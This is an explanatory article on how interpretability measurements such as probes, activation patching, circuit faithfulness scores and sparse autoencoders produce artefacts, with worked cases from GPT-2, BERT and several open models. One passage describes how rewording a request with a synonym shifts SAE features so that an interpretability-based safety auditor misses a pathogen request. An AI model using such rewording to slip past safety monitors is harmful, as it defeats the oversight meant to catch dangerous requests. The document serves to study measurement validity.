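# How to classify and report spurious results in interpretability measurements

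## What interpretability methods measure

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of the networks studied are language models, which take in text and return a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that they do not design the mechanisms that training produces and almost never understand them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to work out those mechanisms. Much of its evidence is numerical, such as the accuracy of a classifier, a percentage of performance recovered, or a gap between two scores.

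An instrument is the whole procedure that turns a network's activations or weights into a numerical measurement. It includes the code, prompts, settings and analysis. A finding is a claim about the network based on one or more of these measurements.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one of Meta's Llama models splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each change it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

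Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result, with some rescaling steps left out, as

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum over layers 1 to ℓ of (attention output + MLP output)

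where h(0) is the token's starting vector. This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to it, or take one term out and see what happens to the rest of the computation.

An activation in the language model GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the 768 numbers. Researchers look for directions because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, while a direction that combines many neurons sometimes tracks a single concept. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, they multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add the products.

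### The main instruments

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect one layer's activations on several thousand sentences, label each sentence true or false, train the classifier on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that this kind of classifier can recover the label from those activations, though it is usually taken to mean that the layer "encodes" truth. It does not show whether the model uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the open problems, because probes detect correlations, which need not be causal.

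Feature attribution starts from one input and one output score, and gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel) a share of the score. Researchers read a large share as a sign that the output depended on that part. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, alter or remove parts of the input and record the effect. Integrated gradients needs a neutral baseline input. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, averages the slope of the output with respect to each part along the way, and multiplies that average by how much the part changed:

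attribution = (value in the input − value in the baseline) × average slope along the path

The same formula works on connections between components inside the network as well as on words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes one such method, EAP-IG, as the state of the art for deciding which connections matter to a task.

Unlike probes and attribution scores, ablation and activation patching require the researcher to alter activations. In an ablation, the researcher replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over a set of prompts, and measures how much the output worsens. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run of the same model. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one activation swapped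 for its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers usually measure the change in logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that what a patching experiment can find depends on the pair of prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the components that handle landmarks, while swapping an English sentence for its Italian translation locates those that handle language and may miss the landmark components entirely. The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose a component C works only when it receives a signal from both A and B. Restoring A alone in the broken run will have no effect, but breaking A alone in the working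 run will make the output collapse. Restoring tests whether A is sufficient and breaking tests whether it is necessary, so the same component can score near zero or very high in two experiments that are both called patching.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a given task. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness. In the version Wu and colleagues use, M is a measure of task performance, "clean" prompts call for the behaviour and "corrupted" ones are altered so as to call for something else:

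faithfulness = [M(circuit, clean) − M(circuit, corrupted)] ÷ [M(model, clean) − M(model, corrupted)]

A score of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit's performance changes between the two prompts by the same amount as the model's does. Researchers usually take a score near 1 to show that they have found the parts of the model that perform the task. The ratio can also be greater than 1 or less than 0.

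Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses patching to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first summing the first two and storing the result. The researcher picks the activations that might hold this partial sum, often by training a map to find suitable directions. The network then runs on 1, 2, 3, but with those activations copied from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. IIA is the share of such trials in which the output matches the prediction. Researchers usually treat a high value as evidence that the network computes the hypothesized variable and stores it in the chosen activations.

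Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without a hypothesis in advance. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, but they are different from the input features in feature attribution. For each token, the SAE returns a short list of active features and their strengths. The people who train it also report how much of the original activation it fails to reproduce. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "mentions of Paris". Researchers usually infer that the model represents that concept. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly. It must predict the concept, and changing it must change the model's behaviour accordingly.

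Steering vectors test that second condition directly. The researcher takes a direction, often the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes. The researcher then measures the change in behaviour, for instance in the percentage of requests the model refuses. A large change suggests that the direction controls refusal but, as Barez and colleagues caution, does not rule out other ways the model could represent it. The size of the effect also depends on the layer and the multiple the researcher picked.

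### One measurement, from prompts to published sentence

In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which describes how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. The model is very small by present standards, but researchers still use the task, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls it the most replicated in the circuit-discovery literature.

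Wang and colleagues first chose the prompts. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of places and objects, all single tokens. They then chose to measure success as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over the prompts. On 100,000 examples, the full model scored 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Both figures compare only the two names. The correct name had an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%, perhaps because the model sometimes ranks another word above both names.

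The proposed circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at specified positions in the sentence. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the name that remains. The experiments did not intervene on the MLPs, so the circuit could use whatever they contribute.

Wang and colleagues switched off the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages rather than zeros, because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. They computed the averages over prompts built from the same templates, but with three unrelated names in each sentence. This keeps the grammar and removes the information that one name occurs twice. Averages over the original prompts would have kept that information and made the circuit's task easier.

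Wang and colleagues' last choice was how to summarize the results. They averaged the logit difference over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. The circuit's average differed from the model's average of 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so they wrote that the circuit "achieves 87% of the performance" of the model. Subtracting gives the circuit an average of 3.10. The 87% is a ratio of logit differences. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and 3.10 to about 22 to 1, so the circuit keeps about 63% of the model's odds.

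Wang and colleagues did not treat the 87% as proof. A simpler circuit, without several of the heads they had found, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checks that the two still agree. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal drove them apart by up to 3.09. (That also happens to be 87% of 3.56, and it is bad news where the other 87% is good.)

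Two years later, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit, changing one setting at a time. Wang and colleagues had described a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages, and when they ablated at every position. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than the original calculation. Some single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues, who studied such extremes on other circuits, attribute them largely to the definition of the score, which divides by the model's own effect and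 so becomes very large when that effect is small.

The 87% is still correct for attention heads under mean ablation on those templates, but quoting it as a property of GPT-2 is misleading.

### Random and systematic error

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests, has a compact way to describe the situation:

observed score = true score + error

Measurement error has a random part and a systematic part, which need different remedies. Random error varies between repetitions and tends to cancel out in an average. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of their average is 0.1 logits over 100 prompts and 0.01 over 10,000. Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction, so collecting more data does not remove it.

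For example, Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the circuit above is consistently higher when the sentence names the subject first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") than when it names the indirect object first. A researcher who tested only subject-first sentences would therefore overestimate the circuit's faithfulness on the task as a whole. Testing more subject-first sentences would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

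Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, similarly separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the method. To measure the first, they draw 100 new datasets at random from the original one and run the whole circuit search on each. To measure the second, they hold the data fixed and vary the method. The resulting circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of variation. Varying the method shows that a number depends on a setting, but not which setting is correct.

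Sometimes no setting is correct in general. Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the right answer should be beyond dispute. In one of them, a connection carries only information about word position, which is the same for every input. Overwriting it with zeros destroys that information and breaks the program, but overwriting it with values from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation, and the "true" circuit is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation. Likewise, the true score in the equation above is defined only once the researcher has stated what the score is supposed to measure.

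### Why a faulty instrument is hard to notice

An interpretability instrument with the wrong baseline, an unsuitable reference set or an overly flexible classifier usually runs without an error message and returns a plausible number. The calculation does not check whether the property being measured is present. A probe's accuracy lies between 0 and 1 whatever the activations contain, an SAE finds features in any activations it receives, and some instruments give high scores even on untrained networks.

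A faithfulness score of 300% is an obvious warning, but a score of 87% could come from a sound procedure or from two errors that offset each other. A researcher can detect random error by repeating the run on fresh prompts. Systematic error stays the same across those runs, so to find it the researcher has to change the instrument or test it on a case where the answer is already known.

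## What counts as an artefact of measurement

A result is an artefact of measurement if it would have appeared, at about the same size, even if the model lacked the reported property. Suppose a probe recovers "truth" from a layer with 90% accuracy. The result is an artefact if the same probe would have scored 88% on a layer that holds no information about truth, but not if it would have scored 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If it would have scored somewhere in between, part of the 90% is an artefact, and the definition does not set a cut-off for classifying the result as a whole.

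Researchers can't remove one property from a trained model without changing anything else, so they estimate what the measurement would be without that property by using a substitute, such as an untrained network or, for probes, a control task with arbitrary labels. An artefact can also be correct by chance. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right in a 20-degree room, but its reading is not evidence of the room's temperature.

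### Five things easily mistaken for artefacts

Random error is the easiest to distinguish from an artefact, because it does not recur when the measurement is repeated. Suppose a steering vector has no effect, and the model normally refuses half of one kind of request. On samples of 50 requests, the refusal rate will typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points, so one run may show 58% and the next 46%. The 58% is not an artefact. But the analysis is part of the instrument, and a careless analysis can turn random error into an artefact. A researcher who tries 1,000 vectors that have no effect, each on 50 new requests, and reports only the highest refusal rate will almost always report 70% or more, and would do so again with another 1,000 vectors.

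Models also rely on correlations that people would consider spurious, and a measurement that detects this reliance is not an artefact. Suppose a model rates long film reviews as favourable because the long reviews in its training data usually were. An attribution method that gives length a large share of the score has correctly described a flawed model, since the share would have been small if the model had ignored length. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a real case. Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers only on adversarial images, which carry small alterations designed to cause misclassification, and the classifiers still did well on ordinary photographs. When they removed from the training images the patterns that people cannot recognise, classifiers became harder to fool but less accurate, so the classifiers had been using patterns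 that were present in the data. However, a score that depends on a correlation found only in the researcher's test material is an artefact. For example, a probe for truth can score well by detecting length if the true sentences happen to be shorter than the false ones.

Information can be present in a model but unused. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that takes in a number, passes it through three hidden units and returns the same number. The first unit holds a perfect copy of the input, but its connection to the output has a weight of zero. A probe on that unit would recover the input without error. This would show that the unit holds the input, but not that the network uses the unit, because the probe would score the same whatever the connection's weight.

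Several explanations may fit a network equally well. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that a computation of x − x + x copies its input in two ways. One researcher may report that the first term carries the input while the other two cancel, and another that the last term carries it while the first two cancel. Neither result is an artefact, but it would be a mistake to present either explanation as the only one.

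Finally, researchers may describe a sound measurement too strongly. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, rewrites a fact in a language model by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. After the edit, the model may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit's success does not show that the layer had stored the fact, because Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers that supposedly do not store it. The remedy is to report only that changing the layer changes the answer.

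Taken literally, the definition would count this and every other overstatement as an artefact, since the ROME edit would have succeeded even if the layer had not stored the fact. To separate artefacts from overstatements, the definition must refer to the property that the procedure was meant to establish. ROME is meant to change a model's answer, and it does. A procedure meant to locate the fact would fail if it gave the same result in layers that do not store it.

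### Neuron 221

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether single neurons in its last layer had meanings that people could recognise. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

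The sentences that neuron 221 responded to most differed between datasets. On the Quora questions, they included questions such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" On one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions would have called it a neuron for song titles.

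To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for a shared pattern in groups of ten sentences. The annotators did not know which groups came from the top of a ranking and which were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 groups for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 for random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 for random sentences (14%). On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

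The samples are small, but they are enough to apply the definition. The claim that neuron 221 encodes song titles rests on its top sentences sharing a theme, but the top sentences of an arbitrary direction share a theme just as often. The pattern is therefore an artefact when used as evidence about that neuron, but not when used as evidence about BERT, because random sentences rarely show a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the ten neighbours differ between collections. The annotators are a third cause, since the one who reported the most patterns per group reported almost three times as many as the one who reported the fewest.

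Bolukbasi and colleagues' results suggest that a few directions in BERT track the same thing across datasets, while others do so only within one kind of text. They divided each neuron's range into fifths and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection of text, and for 1.9% in all four collections at once, where chance would produce almost none. Later summaries omit some of this. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts as "entirely unrelated" across datasets and counts Bolukbasi and colleagues among those misled by the illusion, although they exposed it.

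BERT is an old model, and researchers now name SAE features more often than neurons. But they still usually choose a name by looking at the text that activates the feature, so the 2021 advice to check a name on several datasets still applies.

### How a dormant pathway produces an effect

The BERT experiment only observed activations, and one might hope that intervening on them would be safer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that an intervention can mislead as well. Their toy network has three hidden units:

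| Hidden unit | Value for input x | Weight to the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | disconnected: varies with the input, cannot affect the output |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | dormant: could affect the output, never varies |
| 3 | x | 1 | carries the input to the output |

Now patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 in equal parts.

1. The run on 5 has hidden values (5, 0, 5), and the run on 1 has (1, 0, 1).
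2. The two runs differ along the chosen direction only because unit 1 differs, by 4.
3. Patching makes the second run match the first along that direction. Since the direction is half unit 1 and half unit 2, this adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although unit 3 still holds 1. Patching either unit 1 or unit 2 alone would have done nothing, because unit 1's weight is zero and unit 2 is 0 in both runs. Patching the combination works because it moves the variation in unit 1 into unit 2, which the network never does by itself.

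In a language model such as GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, and a matrix then compresses them into the 768 that join the residual stream. The hidden numbers can therefore vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on the "Mary and John" task. This MLP lies between attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers, which read that signal. The researchers searched the MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way.

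DAS found a direction that reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%. At 100%, the two names would be equally likely. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%, so that part was responsible for most of the effect. Patching the layer's entire hidden activation increased the logit difference by 8%. By contrast, a direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the difference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% after a similar removal.

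Another experiment comes close to the counterfactual in the definition. Makelov and colleagues computed the patch's effect in an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as the real layer's, and added that effect to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the original effect cannot show that the trained MLP had. However, the random MLP still received the signal that the trained heads had written to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the effect depends more on the layer's position in the network than on its contents.

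### The reply

Several of DAS's developers helped write the reply. They accept that the phenomenon exists and expect it to be common, but they reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, and that a good description of the model need not avoid those directions. In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered facts about how networks represent information.

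To support this, they apply the removal test to unit 3 of the toy network, which both sides accept as the genuine carrier. With the ineffective part removed, patching keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would classify the genuine direction as illusory too. But removing part of a direction shortens the vector, and the 20% comes from using it without rescaling. The "illusory" direction keeps 40% under the same treatment. If both vectors are rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching, both keep 100%. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would strengthen the objection, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.) The test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output number, so the toy example does not settle the dispute.

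A second objection concerns the choice of score. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 switch to the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues consider this rate, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proper measure and interpret it as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour. That is correct when a model gives the two names almost equal probability. But GPT-2's average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, and a cut of 46.7% would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1.

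The reply's own experiments also show why a low IIA is hard to interpret for a single component. Each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% when tested alone, including the two that matter most for the signal, but the output of all the heads together scored about 48%. A component with an IIA of 4.2% may therefore still contribute, so that score alone does not show that DAS had found nothing.

The objection is stronger against a separate experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. There, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply force one particular answer. The experiment with names does not have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

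Both groups conclude that GPT-2 does not keep the name signal in the layer 8 MLP. They disagree about whether DAS had suggested that it does, which depends on the score used. Under the definition, the 46.7% reduction is an artefact if the claim is that the trained MLP carries the signal, but a correct result if the claim is that patching along this direction changes the output. Wu and colleagues defend the second claim, but people usually run such searches to establish the first.

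The two sides of the dispute overlap. Makelov and colleagues thank Geiger for help with writing parts of their paper, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites their paper with Geiger as a co-author. The two sets of advice are also compatible. A researcher can follow both by searching in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch, confirming the direction's role by other means, and training and testing on many separate examples.

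### When the evidence does not single out one explanation

Makelov and colleagues raise a harder objection to their own toy example. The three hidden units are one set of axes for a three-dimensional space, and a rotated set would work equally well. If the "illusory" direction is the first new axis and the other two are chosen suitably, the hidden values for input x are about (0.71x, −1.22x, 0), and the weights to the output are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first axis now carries the input, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The direction that looked like an illusion now has the role that unit 3 had, and the network still computes exactly the same function.

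The toy network's behaviour does not favour one set of axes over another. Makelov and colleagues reply that a real model has distinct components. Making the MLP direction look genuine in the same way would require mixing MLP activations with those of the residual stream, and other research suggests that different components have different functions. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about which units an explanation should use. They admit that they have no definition of a "true" mechanistic explanation, and that two subspaces of the MLP might really carry the signal and cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely, partly because the same would then have to hold for every MLP between two communicating components.

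Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence can distinguish it from competing explanations. Researchers now treat whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable as a separate question, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) both cite a paper with that question in its title.

In a current example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) retrained an existing SAE for one layer of GPT-2 so that it would follow the model more closely when the input changed slightly. The new SAE had 13.9 active features on average, 81% fewer than the old one, which must have had about 73. Since both SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, the number of active features depends on the SAE as well as on GPT-2, and a report that gives the number should name the SAE.

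Ladner and Althoff mainly study whether an SAE, or a similar network that stands in for part of the model, matches what it replaces. In their opening example, a safety auditor sees features about cultivating a pathogen and would block the request. After a slight rewording, the features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. When Ladner and Althoff attacked GPT-2's SAEs by replacing one word of the input with a synonym, the 20 strongest features before and after had an average overlap of 0.37, or about 11 features in common.

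GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of such replacements, so some of the change in features may be an accurate reading of an unstable model rather than an error by the SAE. The proven limit on the retrained SAE's error was about 90% lower, yet Ladner and Althoff could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features, which they attribute to the model. However, a guarantee covers the worst case, so it does not show how much of the usual change comes from GPT-2 and how much from the SAE.

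### Whether the line depends on the question

Buckner, a philosopher, argued in 2020 that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts. Researchers had been asking whether the strange patterns that image classifiers use are signal or noise. The patterns help to predict new cases, which noise does not. Buckner argues that they still may not be real features of the world, because signal processing has a third category, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is an example. It contains information about the position and brightness of the light source, so it isn't noise, but its shape comes largely from the lens and nobody takes it for an object in the scene.

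Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on purpose. J. J. Abrams filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he wanted the future to look bright. The flares are part of the picture, but a viewer who mistook one for a phaser beam would still be wrong.

Buckner's proposed theory would classify artefacts and trace each kind to the design choices that cause it. He cites the checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, which researchers traced to a setting in the network and corrected. He also recommends triangulation, which means asking the same question with several methods. This works only if the methods do not share the setting that causes the artefact, and it is hard to tell which settings to vary without knowing the cause. Lastly, he suggests intervention, because if changing a feature gives control over the thing studied, that is strong evidence that the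 feature is real.

The proposal needs some adjustment before it applies to interpretability. Buckner treats the neural network as an instrument for measuring the world, but in interpretability the network is what is being measured, and the instrument is the probe, patch or SAE. Intervention is also less decisive evidence in this setting. Patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP gave some control over the output, but it did so through a pathway that the patch itself had activated.

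His point about purpose does apply here, because the choice of claim depends on the researcher's interests. Someone who wants to change GPT-2's answers can use the MLP direction as it is, but someone who wants to know how GPT-2 normally arrives at those answers would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Once a researcher has fixed the claim and stated what the model would be like without the property, whether a result is an artefact no longer depends on anyone's interests, although it may be hard to find out. A result is therefore an artefact only in relation to a particular claim, and readers cannot check the label unless the record states that claim.

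## Where artefacts enter a measurement

To measure something inside a network, a researcher must choose test cases, a token position, a layer, a replacement for whatever the experiment removes, and a baseline. Any of these choices can produce an artefact, and so can the way the researcher adds up or reads out the result.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures from one research programme on how language models come to refuse a request. The programme used four open-weight models: OLMo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI), Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba), Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) and GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI). The failures concern projections, baselines and sums, and depend little on the fact that the experiments studied refusal.

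The evidence is narrow because Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each failure on only one or two of the four models, left replication outside the programme to future work, and listed only the failures that someone noticed. But readers can check much of the arithmetic, and other researchers have independently found related errors.

### Replacement values

Researchers studying image classifiers met one of these problems years ago. To check an attribution method, they blurred or blanked the pixels it ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell, treating a large fall as evidence that those pixels mattered. But a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may also fail because a half-blurred photograph is unlike anything in its training data, whichever pixels are blurred.

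*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes some attempts to solve this problem. Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the classifier on the altered images. Several attribution methods then did little better than a random ranking. Later researchers found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can also distort the comparison, and proposed replacements closer to real image content. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes tests on artificial tasks designed so that the relevant pixels are known. The perturbation tests agreed much less with the known answer when the replacement pixels had values absent from the training data.

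Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to put a number on the artefact. They blurred up to 40% of the pixels in each photograph, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. Call the accumulated loss of accuracy F in the first order and U in the second. Each is the sum of a loss from missing information and a loss from the artefact:

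F = F(information) + F(artefact)

U = U(information) + U(artefact)

Brocki and Chung then repeated both runs with rankings borrowed from unrelated photographs. A borrowed ranking contains no information about which pixels matter, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information, and the difference between the new losses, F′ − U′, should come from the artefacts alone. Since U(artefact) cannot be larger than U, it follows that

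F(artefact) ≤ U + (F′ − U′)

Using a slightly tighter version of this limit, Brocki and Chung found that the artefact could account for at most 0.016 of integrated gradients' score of 0.148. The loss from missing information was therefore between 0.132 and 0.148, compared with 0.109 to 0.126 for the plain gradient and 0.051 to 0.081 for a random ranking. These ranges do not overlap, so the correction does not change the order of the three methods. Two other methods scored 0.173 and 0.168, which were too close to separate because the artefact could account for up to 0.010 of each score. The estimate assumes that borrowed rankings cause artefacts as strong as those from genuine rankings, and Brocki and Chung tested it on one classifier with one kind of blur.

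Researchers who ablate parts of a language model face the same choice of replacement values.

### A position where the test cannot work

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether certain directions in OLMo-3 lie inside the three-dimensional subspace spanned by three directions related to moral content. The score is the length of a unit vector's projection onto that subspace, so a direction inside the subspace scores 1 and a direction at right angles to it scores 0.

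The measurement took place at the last token before the model's reply. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson projected held-out moral directions, which should score high, onto the subspace. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Without these two figures, a researcher would have taken a low score for some other direction as evidence that it lies outside the subspace. A low score at this position cannot show that, because even directions known to belong to the subspace do not stand out from random ones.

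The cause is that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The eigenvalues are the variances of the activations along their principal axes. If three axes have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 3² ÷ 3 = 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 10² ÷ 66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one axis. The ratio therefore estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use.

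| Model | Last token before the reply | Last token of the request text | Average over the request text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | – | – |

In a space of d equally variable dimensions, a random direction has on average 3/d of its squared length inside a three-dimensional subspace. With d = 14.7, its expected score is about √(3 ÷ 14.7) = 0.45. If all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small varied equally, it would be only 0.06. Reblitz-Richardson describes the positive control as scoring lower than random directions, but 0.557 is the 95th percentile of the random scores, not a typical one. The estimate for a typical random direction, 0.45, is within the control's range of 0.40 to 0.47, so the moral directions score about the same as average random ones. The test is useless at this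 token whether they score the same as random directions or lower.

The correction is to measure at another position or ask a different question. At the same token, Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for refusing and for moral judgement by their cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The cosine was 0.10 on OLMo, against a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs, and 0.32 on Qwen, against 0.42. A random pair has a typical cosine of about 1 ÷ √14.7 = 0.26 on OLMo and 1 ÷ √8.6 = 0.34 on Qwen. The two directions are therefore no more aligned than chance would produce, and on Qwen they are hardly less aligned, so Reblitz-Richardson goes too far in reading the result as active separation.

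To catch such positions in advance, Reblitz-Richardson proposes a validity gate. It compares the participation ratio of the activations with its value after each entry is shuffled independently across texts, which keeps every variance but breaks the correlations. At the token before the reply, the ratio is only 4% to 8% of the shuffled value in all four models, so the gate rejects that position in every model. This was a mistake for GPT-OSS, since the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. One wrong rejection in four is compatible with a true error rate anywhere between 1% and 81%. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the participation ratio is only a warning, and that a position has to be judged by comparing the positive control with the null.

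### Where to switch off an SAE feature

Researchers often test whether an SAE feature matters by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream at one token and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A feature may be active at a hundred tokens, and researchers usually choose the one where it is strongest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE as well as on the model. A feature's measured effect may therefore differ between two SAEs only because the researcher measured it at two different tokens.

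To isolate the problem, Noël trained six SAEs on each of two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. The six SAEs had the same starting values and the same 12 million training tokens, but he changed one training choice in each, such as the learning rate or the number of active features. Feature 50, for example, therefore began as the same direction in all six. After training, the top token for a feature was the same in any two SAEs for only 13.9% of features on the larger model and 11.3% on the smaller one. Choosing randomly among the tokens where the feature is active would give 3.5% on the larger model, so agreement there was above chance but still low.

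Noël then split the variation in measured effects into parts. One part, the interaction, is large when the SAEs disagree about which features matter. With each SAE measured at its own preferred tokens, the interaction made up 7.6% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. An earlier version of the paper had used this procedure and concluded that a feature's causal importance is not a property of the feature. Noël withdrew that claim after measuring all six SAEs at the same tokens, where the interaction fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. (The 0.0% means that the estimate could not be distinguished from zero.)

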